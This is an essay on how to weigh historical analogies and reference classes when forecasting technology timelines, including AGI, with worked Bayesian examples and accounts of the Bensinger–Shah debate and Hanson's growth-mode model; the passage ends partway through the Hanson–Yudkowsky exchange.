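# How to weigh a few historical analogies when forecasting technology timelines

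## Technology timelines and what history can say about them

A technology timeline is a probability distribution over the dates at which a defined technology might arrive. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to decide how soon to prepare for technologies that do not exist yet, such as commercial fusion power or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Much of the evidence in such a forecast concerns the technology itself, such as how fast prototypes are improving and how much money is being invested. The rest comes from historical analogies, which are past cases used as evidence because they resemble the new one in some relevant respect. Forecasters look for earlier technologies that seem comparable and check what happened to them.

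Good analogies are scarce. People who forecast AGI keep comparing it to powered flight, nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution, partly because few other developments in history were on that scale.

### Why a single date misleads

Forecasters usually state a timeline by giving a year for each of several probabilities. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s that asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for the 50% year was 2081, 41 years later than the median, because some respondents chose very distant dates.

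Forecasts of when a technology will arrive are typically lopsided. It cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive almost arbitrarily late, so the probability curve rises quickly to a peak and then trails off for decades. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In early 2026, Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Either 2028 or 2030 would be an honest one-number summary of this forecast, but each leaves out the one-in-ten chance Kokotajlo gave to a wait of more than 25 years.

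The confusion has affected news coverage. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's at 2031. Several newspapers nevertheless treated 2027 as a confident prediction. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, some then compared that old most-likely year with a newer median, which exaggerated the delay. The forecast has since moved earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

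A bare year also leaves out the chance that the technology never comes, or comes too late to matter. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. It would be easy to quote this as "even odds by 2050". Multiplying through gives roughly 40%. (Such panels have also been running slow: Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found both experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, behind events.)

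Forecast dates can change enormously with the wording of the definition. The institute's panel had to imagine a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a survey whose median dates differed by some 69 years depending on how the question described the technology.

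### Arrival, abruptness and spread

People use historical analogies to answer three questions about a technology, and they often switch between them without noticing. The arrival question is when the technology first works. The abruptness question is whether its performance improves gradually or suddenly. The spread question is how long wide use takes after the first working version.

For electric power, the dates of arrival and widespread use are decades apart. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, so the arrival date is about 1880. Electricity's share of power in American manufacturing was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, as David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in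 Productivity*.

How abrupt the change looks depends on what one measures. David and Wright look at total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. This sharp break came about forty years after the light bulb. The efficiency of generating plants rose rapidly earlier, between 1910 and 1920.

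The delay arose partly because factories already owned serviceable buildings and machines that ran off shafts and belts, driven by water or steam, and scrapping them did not pay. Many owners simply added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor, because a factory could then spread over a single storey and place its machines in the order the work required. This required new plants, which firms built in large numbers only in the 1920s, after electricity prices had fallen and when investment was strong.

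Steam was even slower. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's invention. It realised its potential only with high-pressure engines after 1850.

"Electricity took forty years" is a claim about how long a technology took to spread, so it doesn't help predict when a machine that does not yet work will start working. The historical record is also richest on spread. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries and finds an average adoption lag of 41 years, although lags shortened greatly over that period. No comparable dataset exists for the arrival of technologies that would transform an economy.

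### The curriculum project

The standard illustration of forecasting from past cases comes from education rather than technology. In the 1970s, as he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

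Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox had given an optimistic estimate along with the rest. Now he worked out that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished, and that the ones he could remember finishing had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared, Fox said it was slightly below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it because the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then.

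The members' private estimates came from what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the inside view: forecasting from the details and causes of the case at hand. The team knew how many chapters it had planned and how long two of them had taken. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar cases. The set of cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, here the other curriculum teams, is the reference class. How often an outcome occurred in that class is its base rate, here 40% for failure. (Some writers use "inside" and "outside view" for other contrasts, as EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* warns, for instance between one's own reasoning and a view that takes other people's opinions into account.)

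Fox's record implies a timeline with almost no chance of finishing in the first seven years and a 60% chance of finishing by the tenth. The probability stays at 60% after that because the remaining 40% never finish. If the finishers were spread evenly between seven and ten years, the chance of having finished would reach 50% at nine and a half years. The inside-view estimates did not overlap with the seven-to-ten-year range.

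The story makes the outside view look more reliable than a single case can show. Kahneman himself writes that the close match was "surely a fluke" and should not count as evidence for the method. The general argument is that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. This class was also unusually easy to choose, because several other teams had attempted the same kind of task and an expert on them was in the room. When the choice is less obvious, Kahneman later advised trying more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree, in an interview excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist.

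### Updating in odds form

A base rate gives a starting point, and other evidence should then move it. The probability that a forecaster holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account is the prior. How far the evidence should move it depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is simplest in odds:

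new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a new technology a 20% probability of working within twenty years, or odds of 1 to 4. The forecaster then learns that an earlier technology at a similar stage took only fifteen years, and judges that such a history is three times as probable if the new technology will work within twenty years as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. If the resemblance is weak and the ratio is only 1.2, the probability rises to just 23%. The historical fact is the same in both calculations, so the results differ only because of the forecaster's judgment about how relevant the old case is to the new one.

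Past cases can therefore enter a forecast either as the source of the prior or as evidence that updates it. In the curriculum story, they supplied the prior, and Fox's remark that the team was slightly below average was further evidence, with a likelihood ratio a little under one for the hypothesis that the team would finish. In the technology example, the forecaster already had a prior from another source and used the old case to update it. Using the same case in both ways would be an error because it would count the same evidence twice.

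How much a surprising result should lower confidence in a model depends on how likely rival models said that result was. Before Lifland and colleagues revised their model in November 2026, its most aggressive version gave a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up AI progress as much as newly published estimates implied. Such a result would count heavily against the model if a rival had given it, say, 40%, but it would not change the models' relative standing if every rival had also given it 4%.

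### Why the cases are so few

Fox could think of quite a few curriculum teams, but someone forecasting a transformative technology can usually think of fewer comparable cases. The most obvious reason is that such technologies are rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated AI on a scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, that classes electricity as a "technology of the century" and agriculture as a "technology of the millennium". On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching electricity's level by 2040, a 24% chance of reaching agriculture's, and an 11% chance of reaching the level above that, which has the rise of humans as its example. If the labels are roughly right, the last five hundred years contain about five cases of electricity's rank and hardly any of agriculture's.

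A forecaster can lengthen the list by relaxing the standard. Economists use the term "general purpose technologies" for those that have much room for improvement, have many uses and strongly complement other technologies. Lists of these include the waterwheel, the steam engine, lasers, the internet and the factory system. David and Wright worry that the concept is "getting out of hand", since history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Counting every entry gives the forecaster more cases, but many of them resemble the new technology less, and some may be parts of others.

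The records are also poor. Fox was working from memory, and even the published versions of the story differ. The chance of failure is even in the version reproduced in *Kahneman's planning anecdote* and 40% in the later one. Better-documented history has gaps too. David and Wright had no annual figures for total factor productivity around the First World War, so they had to support their decade averages with data on labour productivity. Even the industrial revolution, one of the most studied subjects in economic history, looked like a sudden take-off until growth accounting made it look gradual.

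Each historical case also has its own causes. American factories electrified just as mass immigration from Europe was ending. Immigration had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, but the war interrupted it, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 ended it. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial labour, relative to the general price level, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of this change and electrification, which were largely independent. The forty-year lag that a forecaster takes from electricity therefore partly reflects that labour history, and the forecaster can't tell how much difference the immigration laws made because there is no second electrification without them to compare.

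For most technologies of this size, that leaves perhaps three or five cases, which are patchily documented and differ from one another in ways that may or may not matter. Ignoring them would repeat the curriculum team's mistake. But treating them as Fox's colleagues should have treated his record would assume a similarity that nobody has established. How much should these few cases count?

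## What a single historical case can and cannot show

Someone who expects a new technology to spread slowly because electricity did is arguing from analogy. The philosopher Paul Bartha describes the usual way of analyzing such arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). The source is the case people already understand, here electricity, and the target is the case they want to know about. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between the two the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that the target may or may not share. Someone forecasting by analogy picks one of these features, such as a forty-year delay, and predicts that the target will have it too.

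### Similarities need a connection to the prediction

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The philosopher Mary Hesse wrote such arguments in two columns, one for each case. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, such as the Earth and Mars each having at least one moon. Vertical relations connect features within a column. Reid's conclusion needs a vertical relation in the Earth's column, between life and sunlight, moons or rotation. His horizontal relations were sound, but he gave very little support for the vertical ones.

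Counting similarities is a poor substitute for examining the vertical relations, because there is no natural way to divide things into properties and whoever makes the argument chooses which ones to list. "Has a moon" and "has a moon that raises tides", for example, could be one property or two. John Stuart Mill nevertheless used such a count to estimate probabilities. If two things agreed in nine of their ten known properties, he put the chance that they would agree in any further one at 0.9.

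Some similarities count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of life on Mars. Ancient Mars was warmer than Mars is today, and so less like Antarctica. But because cold hinders life, the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on present-day Mars. Similarly, a technology that doesn't face one of the obstacles that slowed electricity is less like electricity, but should spread sooner.

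Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, which is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so Franklin conjectured, correctly, that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to attraction by pointed metal, but they occurred together so regularly that the conjecture was reasonable.

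In his own account, Bartha sets two conditions. The source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the predicted one, though it need not be causal. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. Gentner (2025), a psychologist, defines analogy similarly in *Analogy*, as the same system of relations holding in both cases, whether or not the things related are alike.

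Part of the forty-year delay for electricity came from older factories that were not worth scrapping. A forecaster could expect a similar delay for a new way of making steel, because steelworks are also expensive and long-lived. A firm can adopt software that runs on computers it already owns without replacing expensive equipment, so the forty-year figure gives little guidance for such software unless the firm has to rearrange its work as thoroughly as the factories did.

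Very few similarities are enough when they are closely connected to the outcome being predicted. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also dull pain, and trials on animals and then on people showed that it did. Drugs that act on the same bodies in the same way suit this kind of reasoning well. Technologies are much less uniform, and a forecaster often does not know which of their features matter.

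Nobody has found a general formula for how strongly an analogy supports its conclusion, and Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that none exists. Norton holds that each analogy depends on particular facts about the two cases, which people have to investigate one by one. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that analogies are much weaker than statistical arguments, and that people typically use them in subjects they do not yet understand well enough for anything more definitive. An analogy often shows only that an idea is plausible enough to investigate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of plausibility is hard to translate into a probability. A forecaster who needs a number therefore has to estimate it by judgment.

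Forecasters usually know the old cases already, so treating them as new evidence risks counting them twice. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies are useful earlier, when they can help people decide which hypotheses deserve a serious prior.

### What one case proves, and what it only suggests

A single case can show that something is possible. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible, and human brains show that a physical object can do science. But such a case doesn't show when people will build a machine that does the same. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

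One case can also refute a claim that something never happens. The astronomer Simon Newcomb reportedly called flight by heavier-than-air machines "impractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". The Wright brothers showed that it was possible with a twelve-second flight in December 1903, but the Wright Flyer was no use for transport, so "impractical and insignificant" remained accurate for some years.

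One exception does not refute a claim that something is rare, and how much it counts against the claim depends on how rare the event is supposed to be. Suppose one technology in twenty makes a large jump in performance under hypothesis A, and one in four does under hypothesis B. If a forecaster picks a technology without regard to whether it jumped and finds that it did, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 to 0.05, or 5 to 1 in favour of B. If the technology instead improved smoothly, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.75, or only about 1.27 to 1 in favour of A. The ratios for separate cases multiply, so six smooth cases favour A by about 4.1 to 1 and seven by about 5.2 to 1. It therefore takes about seven smooth cases to cancel one jump.

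A single jump can therefore rightly outweigh several smooth cases. (This does not hold if someone cites the atomic bomb because it was a jump, since that choice guaranteed the result.) The forecast itself changes less than "5 to 1" suggests. A forecaster who gives A and B even odds expects the next technology to jump with a probability of 15%, the average of 5% and 25%. After one observed jump, the probability of B rises to five in six and the forecast rises to about 22%. After one smooth case, the forecast falls to about 14%. As long as the forecaster considers only these two hypotheses, no number of jumps can raise the forecast above 25%.

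### Evidence from inside a case

A count uses only one fact about each technology, whether it jumped. The history of a single technology contains far more, and political scientists have a method for using such detail, called process tracing. The investigator starts with several explanations of one outcome and works out what each implies about who knew what, when they knew it, and what they did next. Then the investigator checks the records for those steps.

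Practitioners classify evidence by how strongly it could support or weaken an explanation. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but passing adds little support. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the night of the murder, but so were many innocent people. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does little to weaken one, since few murderers are found holding the weapon. Weaker clues are called "straws in the wind". Very rarely, a piece of evidence is doubly decisive, confirming one explanation and eliminating the others.

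Likelihood ratios express the same distinctions. Suppose a letter has a 30% chance of turning up in the archive if one explanation is right and a 2% chance if its rival is. Finding the letter favours the first explanation by 15 to 1, while failing to find it favours the rival by only 1.4 to 1. Eleven or twelve smooth technologies, at 1.27 to 1 each, would be needed to produce a ratio of 15 to 1. A second, independent piece of evidence as strong as the letter would raise the combined ratio to 225 to 1. More letters of the same sort would add less, because the earlier ones have already made them likely.

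An investigator can test an idea on the case that suggested it, as long as the test uses different facts. For example, a doctor who suspects a rare illness after one odd result orders another test for the same patient, because testing someone else wouldn't show whether this patient has the illness.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, apply this reasoning to a detailed case study using explicit probabilities. They caution that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, but they think the exercise is worthwhile, partly because it can show exactly where two scholars disagree.

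Steam engines and the atomic bomb show what historical detail adds to a count of cases. The first atomic bombs were vastly more powerful than any earlier explosive, whereas steam engines improved over more than a century. A count would include them as one jump and one smooth case, leaving out whether the theory came before the technology. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Sadi Carnot published his theory of the efficiency of heat engines only in 1824, so several generations of engineers had to improve the machine largely by trial and error. The bomb's designers already had the theory to calculate how much energy fission releases before they built anything, and they were drawing on the atomic nucleus, which no earlier explosive had used. A forecaster who knows this can ask whether a new technology relies on a new physical process and whether its makers already understand that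 process.

Process tracing explains the case under study, but even a good explanation may not hold for the next technology. Whether the same cause will operate there is again a question of analogy, so Bartha's second condition applies.

### A bomb imagined in 1800

In September 2021 a group of AI researchers argued online about this step from old technologies to a new one. They had been discussing Paul Christiano's view that AI would advance gradually. His colleague Ajeya Cotra summarised him as saying that new things first appear as feeble prototypes, like the Wright Flyer, and change the world only after a lot of investment and research.

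Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted that the first AGI would be poor compared with later ones, but he did not see why it should also be unimpressive compared with earlier AI. He argued that a prototype's impact depends on how the technology works, and he could think of no physical mechanism that would generally keep first versions weak.

To test the opposing view, Bensinger imagined an alien who tells someone in 1800 that entirely new physics will one day let people build bombs able to destroy at least a city. That person must then estimate the chance that the first such bomb will also ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way. People who gave sudden, overwhelming AI a very small probability because nothing with that much impact had happened before would have to say the same of the bomb destroying the Earth. Bensinger thought that plainly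 wrong. The power of a new kind of bomb depends on physics, and the history of boat and building sizes has almost no bearing on it. Someone in 1800 might have found reasons to suspect that the Earth would survive, but hardly enough to be confident.

Bensinger's other premise was that forecasters already know something about general intelligence, because humans have it and have used it to take over the world. He argued that once forecasters know engineers are building something like a new human, the rate at which technologies in general transform the world hardly matters. He compared worrying about that rate to going into a bookstore and worrying that most shops do not sell books.

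Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the use of the wider record. If new discoveries in a great many fields almost never have a large immediate impact, he thought it reasonable to infer that there is some unidentified reason for this, and to expect that reason to apply to AI until some detail suggests otherwise. One could also respond that fields differ and that the record has no bearing on AI. Bensinger agreed that Shah's argument was valid in form, but doubted that it was strong enough to make sudden, high-impact AI look absurd.

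Shah posited a causal relation, which Hesse calls a "vertical relation", without knowing what it was, much as Franklin did with lightning. The argument depends on the pattern holding in many fields. A single technology that progressed smoothly would give almost no reason to posit a hidden cause.

Shah supposed that, of twenty past technologies, only nuclear weapons had made a sudden jump in their effect on the world. Someone in 1800 should then start at about 5% for the bomb that destroys the Earth, and revise that figure as details come in. "Entirely new physics" is an important detail and should raise the figure, though Shah still would not have thrown out the reference class. For a comparable jump in AI, he also started at about 5% and saw no detail that should change the estimate much. The human brain did not seem to him different in kind from an artificial neural network, and he saw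 no more reason to expect something special when AI reached human level than when bridges first passed ten metres.

He illustrated the method with a random claim, that a stranger named Alice keeps a fake skeleton in her home. We know only that her home is in the United States. It is right to give the claim a probability below 10%, even though the estimate uses nothing specific to Alice. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise the probability modestly, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Someone who visits and sees the skeleton can raise it to almost 100%.

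The 5% was an assumption. A reader who had informally reviewed about fifty technologies put the frequency of big jumps at 24%. Shah thought 24% was reasonable for a jump at some point in a technology's history, but defended a lower figure for AI because the question was about a huge jump at one particular point, when it reached human-level ability. The two figures are almost the same as the rates in hypotheses A and B above, and a few cases could easily favour either.

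Bensinger and Shah were both willing to let details override a base rate, so they mainly disagreed about whether they had the right details. The bookstore comparison works for a person who can already read the sign over the door, and Bensinger thought the human example was such a sign. He likened it to telling people in 1800 that the bomb would use processes like those in the Sun. Shah replied that this would help only if those people knew that the Sun could not be an ordinary fire. In that case they should raise their estimate above 5%, but they should keep it at 5% if they thought the Sun was a very large fire.

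Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, objected to setting base rates aside. Start-ups constantly promise to revolutionise their industries, and their stories, like Bensinger's, sound plausible in detail and depend on facts about some physical domain. Karnofsky did not see how he could assign more than a 5% probability to the kind of jump Bensinger described without assigning as much to a great many of those promises. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on "it depends on the physics" alone, because ignorance of the physics is a reason for uncertainty about every one of those promises.

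### Effort, insight and bias

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought that Bensinger was underrating history. Similarities between domains were only one of three things Ngo thought past cases could reveal. He found the case against relying on such similarities fairly compelling, but thought there might be deep ones nobody understood yet, and mentioned the laws of statistics, which apply in many domains. Past cases could also show how much human effort and insight inventions take. If great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a path that doesn't require one. Finally, past cases could expose biases in prediction. For example, people might usually overestimate the differences between old and new technologies, and be making the same mistake about AGI.

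Bensinger returned to the example of forecasting the nuclear bomb from 1800. Knowing that leaps of insight are rare would not help anyone estimate the bomb's explosive yield, which depends on how nuclear weapons work, however they are developed. Knowing that people overrate the first steam engines would not help much either. He would value even a little uncertain physical reasoning more than weighing suspected biases against each other. But he said the history of technology might be more useful if AGI was not like the bomb in 1800, perhaps because existing systems were already scaled-down versions of humans. Shah agreed and said that most of the remaining disagreement was over whether AGI involved anything like totally new physics. He guessed that it did not, and was more confident of this for AGI that arrived soon.

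Bensinger's reply is convincing about the bomb's yield. Physicists on the Manhattan Project used calculations to investigate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and a list of earlier inventions would have been a poor substitute. The reply is much weaker about the date of the first bomb, because that depended on how many people worked on it, how much their governments spent and how hard the necessary ideas were to find, and other inventions provide evidence about these things.

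Christiano argued that few people were trying to build aeroplanes because the machines would need great improvement before they were worth much. If he was right, the Wright brothers, who were bicycle makers, could build one first because they had little competition. AI research has far more people and money behind it, so a forecaster who wants to know how often a small team surprises a crowded field needs other cases.

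## Choosing which past technologies to compare

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely electric airliners are to make a big jump in performance at some point. The informal review that produced the 24% figure found big jumps in twelve of fifty technologies. Nine of the fifty are vehicles, and four of those had jumped: aircraft, spacecraft, rockets and cars. The three that fly had all jumped. An electric airliner is a technology, a vehicle and a flying machine, so the forecaster can use a base rate of 24%, 44% or 100%, each correctly calculated from the same list.

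Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek describes how one event can fall under several descriptions, and its probability can change with the description. Many philosophers regard the problem as fatal to frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within a class. Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the rival theories, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Someone who calls 24% a degree of belief still needs a reason to choose it over 44%. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also argues that reinterpreting probability does not help, because the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain a belief. The rules of probability require a forecaster's numbers to be consistent with one another, but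 a forecaster could start from any of the three and be consistent.

### Broad classes and narrow ones

The members of the narrowest class most resemble the new case, but there may be too few of them to estimate a rate reliably. The class of flying machines has only three members. Even if the true rate of big jumps among such machines were 50%, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three had big jumps. The full list has fifty members, but they include candles, condoms and roller coasters, which have much less in common with the new case.

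A standard formula separates the two sources of error:

average squared error = (class rate − true chance)² + class rate × (1 − class rate) ÷ number of cases

Here "class rate" is the long-run rate for technologies of that kind, which the available cases only estimate. The first term measures how badly the class matches the new technology, and the second measures the chance error from having few cases. Suppose the airliner's true chance of a jump is 50%. If the class is technologies in general, with a rate of 24%, an estimate from fifty cases has a typical error (the square root of the formula) of about 27 percentage points, nearly all from mismatch. With three perfectly matched cases, the typical error is about 29 points, all from chance. With nine vehicles from a class whose rate is 40%, it falls to about 19 points.

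The vehicles do best here because of the true chance the example assumes, which a real forecaster doesn't know. The forecaster can estimate the second term from the counts, but not the first, which is the mismatch. Someone with thousands of past cases could hold some back and check which classification predicted them best. With nine cases, or three, the forecaster has to judge the mismatch from knowledge of why the old technologies developed as they did.

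### What people have called the outside view

Kahneman's curriculum team had an unusually good reference class, and results like Fox's helped give the outside view its reputation. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that people were also using the term for many other things. He listed several from his memory of hundreds of conversations, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. People had called Cotra's model of AI timelines both an outside view and an inside view. Kokotajlo felt that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class.

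Kokotajlo objected that calling other methods the "outside view" gave them credibility that belonged to reference classes. When he asked people what they meant by the term, some had a dataset, as Tom Davidson did for transformative AI, and others just found the idea weird. People also used the term for bias correction. Someone who thinks their friends are biased towards early dates might push a forecast back by five years, but the five-year figure comes from intuition, and there may be biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo wrote that he loved reference classes themselves, but he wanted people to drop the term and name the method they were using.

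Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bensinger's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented that people would relabel whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". He argued that in the experiments that support the outside view, people predict another case of the same kind, such as how late this year's Christmas presents will be, given how late they were in earlier years. Good forecasters, he said, might extend a straight line from twenty years of data for another five, but they do not pick five past events that all had the same outcome and argue that a sixth belongs with them. Yudkowsky proposed that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the argument is an analogy. Kokotajlo accepted the point and added a note to his post, crediting Yudkowsky, that a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance.

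The curriculum forecast passes this test, because Fox thought his team was only slightly below average. But the test is easiest to pass when the class is miscellaneous. Candles, submarines and nuclear weapons differ so much that almost any new technology would fit among them. The differences also have to affect the outcome, or the forecaster is again just counting properties, as Mill did.

Another commenter doubted that there was a difference in kind. Even with the Christmas presents, somebody has to decide whether to use the last ten years, all of adult life or every year since birth, though that is much easier than choosing a reference class for AI. The commenter did not think reference classes were more open to motivated reasoning than other methods, and wanted people to point out bad uses when they saw them.

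Later reviewers of *Taboo "Outside View"* defended the term "outside view". One argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", which remain useful concepts. Another still used "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either was better. But the second reviewer agreed that when people called Robin Hanson's forecast of the next great acceleration in economic growth an outside view, they overstated the strength of his argument.

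### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson treats the arrival of humans, farming and industry as events of one kind. He models two million years of world output as a series of modes, each growing at its own steady rate. In his preferred version, an old mode producing x and a new one producing y combine as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two outputs add, and a larger a makes the switch sharper. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the change to industry, which makes the second change far more gradual.

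| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain growth | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

(The first row counts doublings of brain size and the others count doublings of world output.) To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up, and the number of doublings before it, would come from the same distributions as the past values. Another speed-up of the usual size would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

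The dates are much less consistent. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using brain growth instead gave 2072. A different way of counting the doublings gave 2067, 2075 or 2120, and a simpler model that added four modes together gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. One author drew all of these dates from the same history, yet they span two centuries, and three had already passed when he revised the paper.

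Hanson's summaries of his forecast also changed over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he described a possible transition within fifty years to a doubling time of between a month and four years. In a later passage quoted by Econlib (2004), he forecast a new growth mode within about seventy years, with a doubling time of seven to sixteen days, and called this a "remarkably precise prediction". He was more cautious in the abstract of the final paper, writing that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he considered the transition either overdue or due by around 2075, with output then doubling every week to month. But that article's own figures, a current doubling time of about 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, imply a doubling time of three weeks to three months. A range of a week to a month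 fits the six-year doubling time in his earlier model.

Hanson tested the method using only data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it dated the full arrival of industry to 2060 rather than the 2020 estimated from the complete data. That model still estimated the eventual doubling time almost exactly, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the method was less reliable about timing than about growth rates.

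By 1900, however, industry was already well under way. A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who has Hanson's figures for brain growth, hunting and farming, and wants to predict the next mode. Speeding up farming by 150 or 250 times gives a doubling time of about six or four years, close to the 6.3 he found for industry. But if farming lasted for as many doublings as hunting, industry would not take over until about the year 3230, some twelve centuries later than in his model. The forecast is out by only 1.3 doublings, each of which took 909 years. (With output doubling every fifteen years, the same miss would now cost about twenty years.)

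Growth has slowed since. When Hanson revised the paper, output was doubling about every 15 years, not every 6.3 years as in his model. He explained the gap by saying that the world was midway through a slow transition, which implied that growth would speed up. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the doubling time of world output at about 25 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the very long acceleration or on the recent stagnation. A forecaster who uses this history therefore also has to choose which of its periods belong in the reference class.

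The early part of that history is also largely reconstructed. Open Philanthropy notes that ancient China and Rome took censuses, but scholars have only rough ideas of population and output for most of the period. Hanson had 54 data points. For the time before 10,000 BC, he replaced decades-old speculation with genetic estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. The geneticists could not reject steady exponential growth over that period, but this is much weaker evidence of such growth than observing it would be.

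### Where the grouping comes from

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI on their shared blog. Hanson had written that another transition seemed perhaps overdue, given the earlier ones. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky asked why the transitions had happened, why they resembled one another and whether the same causes still applied. He thought that if Hanson couldn't answer these questions, Hanson should not be surprised if the pattern stopped. House prices, for example, had risen for a long time and then fallen, even though the causes behind them had not changed much.

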